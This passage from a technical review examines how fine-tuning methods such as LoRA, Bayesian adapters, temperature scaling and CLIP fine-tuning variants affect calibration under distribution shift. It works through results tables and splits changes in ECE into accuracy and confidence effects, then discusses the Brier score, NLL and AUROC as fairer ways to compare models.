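TFB beats temperature scaling on ECE in six cases, often by a wide margin, but loses on both accuracy and NLL in seven. Its lower ECE from formulas to circuits is close to meaningless. In that direction, the 4-billion-parameter model with plain LoRA scored 61.3% with every seed, which is apparently the share of the more common answer. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model scored the remaining 38.7% on circuits, so it seems to have given the less common answer every time. A model that always gave the more common answer a probability of 61.3%, regardless of the circuit, would have an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.667. TFB's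 NLL in the four formulas-to-circuits cases is between 0.65 and 0.68. Its probabilities match its accuracy but carry almost no information about individual circuits.

TFB seems to have added too much noise on this task. On the notation used in training, it raised NLL from about 0.29 to between 0.36 and 0.41, far more than the 0.3% increase that its search allows on the training set. On small Winogrande, it added too little noise and left most of the overconfidence in place. An adapter that has memorised its training questions has a training NLL close to zero, so a limit of 0.3% allows very little noise.

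### From OpenBookQA to MMLU

The third test repeats the older protocol of training on OpenBookQA and testing on MMLU. Samplawski and colleagues consider it a poor test because the results depend so much on what the model already knew, and they put it in the appendix. It is still useful for studying calibration, since the models are less accurate and more overconfident on MMLU than on OpenBookQA. The test uses five subjects from a corrected edition of MMLU: biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The table gives the average ECE across the five subjects, in points.

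| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 30.6 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 22.2 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| BLoB | 13.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| ScalaBL | 14.8 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| TFB | 21.2 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 15.2 |

Temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the Bayesian adapters in 78 of 100 comparisons, which cover four adapters, five subjects and five model sizes. ScalaBL comes closest to matching it. It beats temperature scaling on biology with all five models, and its average NLL is slightly better for the two smallest models and slightly worse for the other three.

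Small gaps in this table mean little because the corrected MMLU has only about 100 questions per subject. With 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 7 to 10 points by chance, and the temperature-scaled models are not far above that. By contrast, temperature scaling had left errors of 16 to 23 points on MMLU for LLaMA2-7B.

Laplace-LoRA's result with the largest model again shows how underconfidence can look like robustness. Its ECE on OpenBookQA itself was 15.2 points, although it got only 5.3% of the answers wrong, so it was clearly underconfident there. On MMLU its ECE fell slightly to 14.4 points, while every other method's rose.

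C-LoRA had large errors on chemistry and physics questions. Plain LoRA on Qwen3-8B had a smaller error on chemistry (18.2 points) and a similar one on physics (31.0), though the two methods were tested on different models.

### Bayesian-LoRA and its baselines

Lin and colleagues report a more favourable result in their Bayesian-LoRA paper, first posted in January 2026. Their method generates each adapter matrix from a small random matrix, here 9 by 9, whose distribution is learned during training. A learned transformation also allows this distribution to be non-Gaussian. At test time the method averages four draws. They trained Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on the same six shifted sets as Yang and colleagues. Their baselines do include temperature scaling. The figures are ECE in points.

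| Test set | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Full Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 6.3 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 16.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 16.1 | 22.3 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 22.7 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 17.4 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA beats temperature scaling on five of the six sets, with margins of 4 to 6 points on computer science, law and health. On engineering it does worse and is also 7 points less accurate (37.5% against 44.4%). Lin and colleagues explain the gains by saying that uncertainty learned in training remains reliable under a large shift, while a correction fitted after training does not. But BLoB also learns its uncertainty in training, and it beats temperature scaling on only three of the six.

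The baseline results for temperature scaling and full Laplace match, to the printed precision, those from the second test by Yang and colleagues, which used a held-out set to choose the checkpoint. The results on shifted data for plain LoRA and last-layer Laplace match the first test, in which training ran for 5,000 steps. Lin and colleagues therefore compare their own early-stopped model with a last-layer Laplace model that was not early-stopped, whose ECE on law is 33.6 points. In the second test, last-layer Laplace had an ECE of 15.7 on law, slightly better than Bayesian-LoRA's 16.5. With the second test's figures throughout, last-layer Laplace has the lower ECE on four of the six sets, all but computer science and health.

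Bayesian-LoRA also trains with label smoothing, which on its own greatly lowered RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG in Desai and Durrett's experiments. One result suggests that smoothing doesn't fully explain the method's better calibration. When Lin and colleagues reduced its randomness almost to zero, its ECE on OpenBookQA was 9.8 points, the same as plain LoRA's, compared with 5.7 for the full method. If that run also used smoothed labels, the improvement came from the learned uncertainty. But they ran this check only in-distribution, while the most important gains over temperature scaling are on MMLU.

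## How much of each improvement is accuracy and how much is calibration

On the engineering questions, Lin and colleagues' Bayesian-LoRA had a higher ECE than ordinary LoRA with temperature scaling (20.4 points against 16.1), but it was also less accurate (37.5% against 44.4%). If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their mean confidences were 57.9% and 60.5% (accuracy plus ECE). In that case, Bayesian-LoRA was less confident on average, and its higher ECE came entirely from its lower accuracy.

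Accuracy can also make a method look better calibrated than it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of two models that are 100% confident in every answer. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 30 and 20 points, although their confidence is equally useless.

### Splitting a change in ECE

ECE adds up the distances between confidence and accuracy in all the bins. If a model is overconfident in every bin, all these differences have the same sign and the sum simplifies:

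$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

When two models are overconfident in every confidence bin on the same test data, the difference between their ECEs is the difference in mean confidence minus the difference in accuracy. A 7-point fall in ECE might come from a 2-point rise in accuracy and a 5-point fall in mean confidence.

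The signed gap is enough to check the assumption. Let $O$ be the part of ECE from overconfident bins and $U$ the part from underconfident ones. ECE is $O + U$ and the signed gap is $O - U$, so

$$U = \frac{\text{ECE} - \text{signed gap}}{2}.$$

If a model's ECE equals its signed gap, no bin is underconfident. The split would be wrong for the model in the earlier example, which had an ECE of 12 points and a signed gap of zero, because it had 6 points of overconfidence and 6 of underconfidence.

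The papers behind the figures below don't report signed gaps, so the splits depend on the assumption, though less than one might expect. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. So if the original model is overconfident in every bin and the improved one is not, the true fall in confidence is at least as large as the calculated one.

### The split on shifted data

The table splits the fall in ECE for six comparisons from earlier sections. Oh and colleagues measured the CLIP results, which are averages over five shifted ImageNet test sets. The RoBERTa result comes from He and colleagues. The Laplace-LoRA result is for the LLaMA2-7B adapter trained for 5,000 steps. All figures are in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

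| Comparison | Fall in ECE | From accuracy | From confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full fine-tuning to LP-FT | 7.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning to WiSE-FT | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning to FLYP | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning to CaRot | 14.0 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B, LoRA to Laplace-LoRA (law) | 10.5 | −0.1 | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa, full fine-tuning to LoRA (MNLI) | 2.4 | −2.4 | 4.7 |

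Higher accuracy accounts for a third of LP-FT's advantage over full fine-tuning, half of WiSE-FT's, and more than half of FLYP's. All of Laplace-LoRA's improvement on law, however, comes from lower confidence.

For RoBERTa with LoRA, the drop in ECE understates the drop in confidence, because accuracy fell too. The model classified 2.4% fewer of the MNLI examples correctly, which alone would have raised ECE by the same amount. Since ECE fell instead, mean confidence must have dropped from about 84% to 79%. This supports the earlier explanation that LoRA fits its training data less closely.

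The averages for CLIP hide large differences between test sets. Accuracy explains 56% of LP-FT's improvement on ImageNet-A but only 13% on the sketches. WiSE-FT's result on ImageNet-R is harder to interpret, because its accuracy was 7.1 points higher than that of full fine-tuning but its ECE was only 4.2 points lower. Either averaging the weights raised confidence on these images by almost 3 points, or the averaged model was underconfident in some bins. In the second case, WiSE-FT lowered average confidence by more than the 4.9 points in the table.

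The split also slightly overstates accuracy's contribution. It treats mean confidence as independent of accuracy, but most models are more confident when they are right, so confidence tends to rise with accuracy. If mean confidence is 20 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, getting one percentage point more answers right raises mean confidence by 0.2 points and lowers ECE by 0.8 points instead of 1. On that assumption, accuracy accounts for 1.9 points of LP-FT's improvement and confidence for 5.2.

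### What remains after temperature scaling

Lower confidence may come only from smaller logits, which temperature scaling can produce for any model. Oh and colleagues fitted a temperature on ImageNet for each of their fine-tuned CLIP models, then remeasured ECE on the shifted sets. The last two columns of the table give accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest mean confidence each model could have had.

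| Method | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE before scaling (points) | Shifted ECE after scaling (points) | Highest possible confidence before (%) | Highest possible confidence after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 57.50 | 21.86 | 12.59 | 79.4 | 70.1 |
| LP-FT | 59.92 | 14.68 | 9.79 | 74.6 | 69.7 |
| Lipsum-FT | 61.04 | 9.14 | 9.98 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| CaRot | 62.55 | 7.91 | 9.31 | 70.5 | 71.9 |

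(The table omits FLYP because the paper prints the same scaled results for it as for untuned CLIP, so at least one of the two rows must be a mistake.)

Scaling, which fits a single number on ordinary ImageNet images, reduces the difference between full fine-tuning and LP-FT from 7.2 points to 2.8. Of the remaining 2.8 points, 2.4 match the difference in accuracy. Before scaling, LP-FT's lower confidence accounted for 4.8 points, and scaling gives full fine-tuning nearly all of that benefit. On these results, LP-FT gets more of the shifted images right but has little calibration advantage beyond a better logit scale.

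CaRot's lead over LP-FT shrinks even more, from 6.8 points to 0.5. Scaling lowered CaRot's ECE on ImageNet from 4.7 points to 4.0 but raised it overall on the shifted sets. This is good evidence that CaRot was underconfident on ImageNet, so that the fitted temperature was below 1 and raised its confidence everywhere. Consistent with this, ECE fell on ImageNet-R, where CaRot is most accurate, and rose on the other four shifted sets. Much of CaRot's low ECE under shift therefore seems to come from its underconfidence on ImageNet. That underconfidence can still be useful when a shift is expected, since unscaled CaRot had a lower ECE on the shifted sets than any of the scaled models.

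WiSE-FT brings the fully fine-tuned model to almost the same ECE on shifted data as temperature scaling, but with only about half the drop in confidence (4.9 points against 9.3), because it also raises accuracy to 62.4%. The paper doesn't report results for temperature scaling the WiSE-FT model. If scaling lowered that model's mean confidence to 70.1%, its ECE would be about 8 points.

These calculations are rougher than those before scaling, because full fine-tuning still had an ECE of 4.6 points on ImageNet at its chosen temperature. Oh and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising ECE on ImageNet instead of the usual NLL. If every bin had still been overconfident, a higher temperature would have reduced ECE further, so the scaled model was probably overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. The same may be true on the easier shifted sets.

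### Why a fitted temperature often fails under shift

A two-class example shows why a temperature fitted in-distribution is usually too low for shifted data. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 on every example, so its confidence is 98%. NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time on the fitting data, the best temperature is 4/ln 9, or 1.8. If it has the same logits on new data but is right only 70% of the time, the best temperature is 4.7. With the old temperature, its confidence stays at 90%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

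The old temperature remains right only if confidence falls on its own by as much as accuracy does. A change in the share of wrong answers is enough to make a temperature stop working, even if the images look the same. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, showed this with a ResNet-152 and ordinary ImageNet images by fitting temperatures on sets with different proportions of misclassified images. The original set had 0.27 wrong answers for every right one. Temperatures fitted on sets with a similar ratio worked well on ordinary test images, and those fitted on much easier or harder sets worked worse.

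Their solution adjusts the temperature to each new dataset without labels. It fits one temperature on the original set and another on a very hard set, in which wrong answers outnumber right ones by ten to one. It then mixes the two according to the model's mean confidence on the new data:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{T_{\text{easy}}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{mean confidence on the new data}}{\text{mean confidence on the original data}}.$$

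If the two temperatures are 1.25 and 10, and mean confidence falls from 80% to 60%, then $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the new temperature is 1.6. Zou and colleagues report that the method generally improved calibration under shift without harming it in-distribution. Earlier methods that added noise to the fitting images often worsened in-distribution calibration because they applied the same correction to every test set.

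The method relies on confidence falling when the data become harder. A model whose confidence hardly drops gets almost no extra correction, even though it may need the most. Llama3-8B with LoRA is probably such a case, since its confidence apparently stayed near 97% on every shifted test set.

In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP with test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the text prompt to each test image without using a label. On 11 datasets, tuning raised average accuracy from 64.0% to 65.2% but also raised ECE from 4.3 to 11.3 points. Since accuracy improved, the increase in ECE must have come from the model's confidence. ECE fell sharply when they kept the tuned model's answers but replaced its confidence with that of untuned CLIP for the same image.

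But combining one model's answer with another's confidence doesn't give a proper set of class probabilities. Liang and colleagues therefore chose a temperature for each image that brought the tuned model's confidence close to untuned CLIP's on altered copies of the image. This reduced ECE to 4.3 points without changing accuracy. The method from Murugesan and colleagues, which matches the range of the logits, reduced ECE only to 9.9 points.

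On variants of ImageNet, a version that also averages predictions over the altered copies reduced ECE from 11.9 points to 5.4 and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Higher accuracy can therefore account for about a third of the reduction in ECE. The approach needs a pretrained model that can already do the task and is well calibrated on the new data.

### How bins and sample size affect ECE

A difference in ECE can also come from how it is measured. Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin, so wide bins can hide miscalibration. The earlier model, which had an ECE of 12 points with two bins, would have an ECE of zero with a single bin. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that bin size can reverse conclusions about how accuracy relates to calibration, especially among models with very different accuracies.

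Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains fewer predictions and chance has more influence on its accuracy. If $n_m$ predictions in a bin are each right with probability $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}.$$

ECE averages the absolute size of these chance deviations, so they don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated bin of 100 predictions has an average error of about 1.7 points if each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, and 3.9 points if each has a 60% chance. A model that is less accurate on shifted data therefore gets a higher ECE from chance alone. Because this bias differs between models, *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) warns against ranking them by ECE or by a related measure whose bins all contain the same number of predictions.

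Chance matters little for a 7-point difference on ImageNet, but it matters for RoBERTa on MNLI. With ten bins and about 5,000 test examples, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 1 point. LoRA's was 1.7, so some of its bins probably look underconfident only by chance. Its mean confidence could have been anywhere from 75.8% to 79.2%. If full fine-tuning was overconfident throughout, LoRA lowered mean confidence by 4.7 to 8.1 points.

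### A fairer comparison

A comparison of two fine-tuning methods should start with the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, reported next to accuracy and ECE on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. The signed gap shows whether a method reduces overconfidence or only makes the model underconfident in-distribution, an error that the distribution shift then offsets. Laplace-LoRA on the largest Qwen3 model is an example of the second case, and CaRot probably is too.

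Yang, Zhang and colleagues compare the methods at equal accuracy by reweighting a model's right and wrong answers after training. To compare a model of accuracy $a_A$ with a less accurate one of accuracy $a_B$, they multiply the weight of its right answers by $a_B/a_A$ and that of its wrong answers by $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$. A second version keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. A third has each model rate the same set of answers, including the other model's.

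The study compared large language models with small ones, and models answering with and without a reasoning stage. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of the three methods changed which model had the lower ECE. The study did not cover fine-tuning methods, but LP-FT, WiSE-FT and LoRA all change accuracy, so comparisons of their ECE could be affected in the same way.

However, reweighting can introduce errors. Suppose one model always has a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time, while another always has a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the more accurate model's answers to an accuracy of 60% leaves its confidence at 80% and gives it an ECE of 20 points. Some of the reversals may therefore penalise models for being more accurate and correspondingly more confident. Keeping only the questions on which the models agree would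 instead leave out the examples where the choice of method mattered. It is safer to choose training settings that give both methods the same accuracy, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did when they compared how much LoRA and full fine-tuning forget.

Both models should then have a temperature fitted on in-distribution data. This removes from the comparison any improvement that could be gained from a labelled validation set without changing the training method. On the law questions, for example, full Laplace-LoRA had no advantage over plain LoRA with a fitted temperature.

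Fitting a temperature on the shifted data requires labels that are usually missing, so it is useful as a diagnostic but not as a calibration method. It shows how well the model could do if its overall logit scale were corrected. If two methods still differ in ECE at their best temperatures, the difference must come from how they distribute confidence among examples or from their accuracy. To avoid fitting and testing on the same examples, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half and test it on the other, then average the results over five such splits. They used this procedure on in-distribution data, but it works equally well on a shifted test set.

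NLL at the best temperature measures the quality of all the class probabilities without the effect of the logit scale. Ashukha and colleagues found that comparing NLL without temperature scaling can produce almost any ranking. After scaling, several Bayesian networks, including ones with the kind of Laplace approximation that Laplace-LoRA uses, lost most of their lead over ordinary networks. But NLL after scaling still depends heavily on accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across their models was above 0.95, compared with 0.86 or more before scaling. They studied image classifiers without a distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* similarly found that ECE after temperature scaling was almost proportional to the error rate.

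### Separating calibration from useful confidence

Even at equal accuracy, a model can have a low ECE when its confidence does not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, gave a Vision Transformer the same confidence on every ImageNet photograph, equal to its accuracy on 10,000 held-out ones. On the other 40,000, ECE fell from 9.4 points to 0.2, compared with 2.6 under temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed at 85.1%, so accuracy and ECE together did not reveal the problem. It was visible in NLL, which rose from 0.65 to 1.45, whereas temperature scaling lowered NLL to 0.57.

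The Brier score can separate the two properties. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

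Here $a$ is overall accuracy. Resolution is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others contain many wrong ones, so confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Higher resolution lowers the score, and a lower score is better. Chidambaram and Ge use related decompositions, which also exist for NLL. They recommend reporting calibration together with a score of this kind.

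The model in the earlier example made 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 (80% right) and 40 at 0.6 (60% right). Its Brier score is 0.006 (calibration error) − 0.0096 (resolution) + 0.2016 (accuracy term) = 0.198. If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall from 6 points to zero, but its Brier score would rise to 0.2016 because it would lose all its resolution. A similar loss of resolution made TFB's low ECE on logic circuits nearly meaningless.

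The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In a two-class task, temperature scaling can't change AUROC, so it measures the order of the predictions independently of their overall confidence. With more classes, scaling can change the order slightly.

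Ashukha and colleagues argue that AUROC is not comparable between models because each model makes different mistakes, and so has a different set of right and wrong answers to separate. A more accurate model may have a lower AUROC because it no longer makes the obvious mistakes. They recommend rejecting the same share of each model's least confident predictions and comparing accuracy on the rest. For example, a hospital whose doctors can review 20% of the scans would compare how often each model is right on the other 80%.
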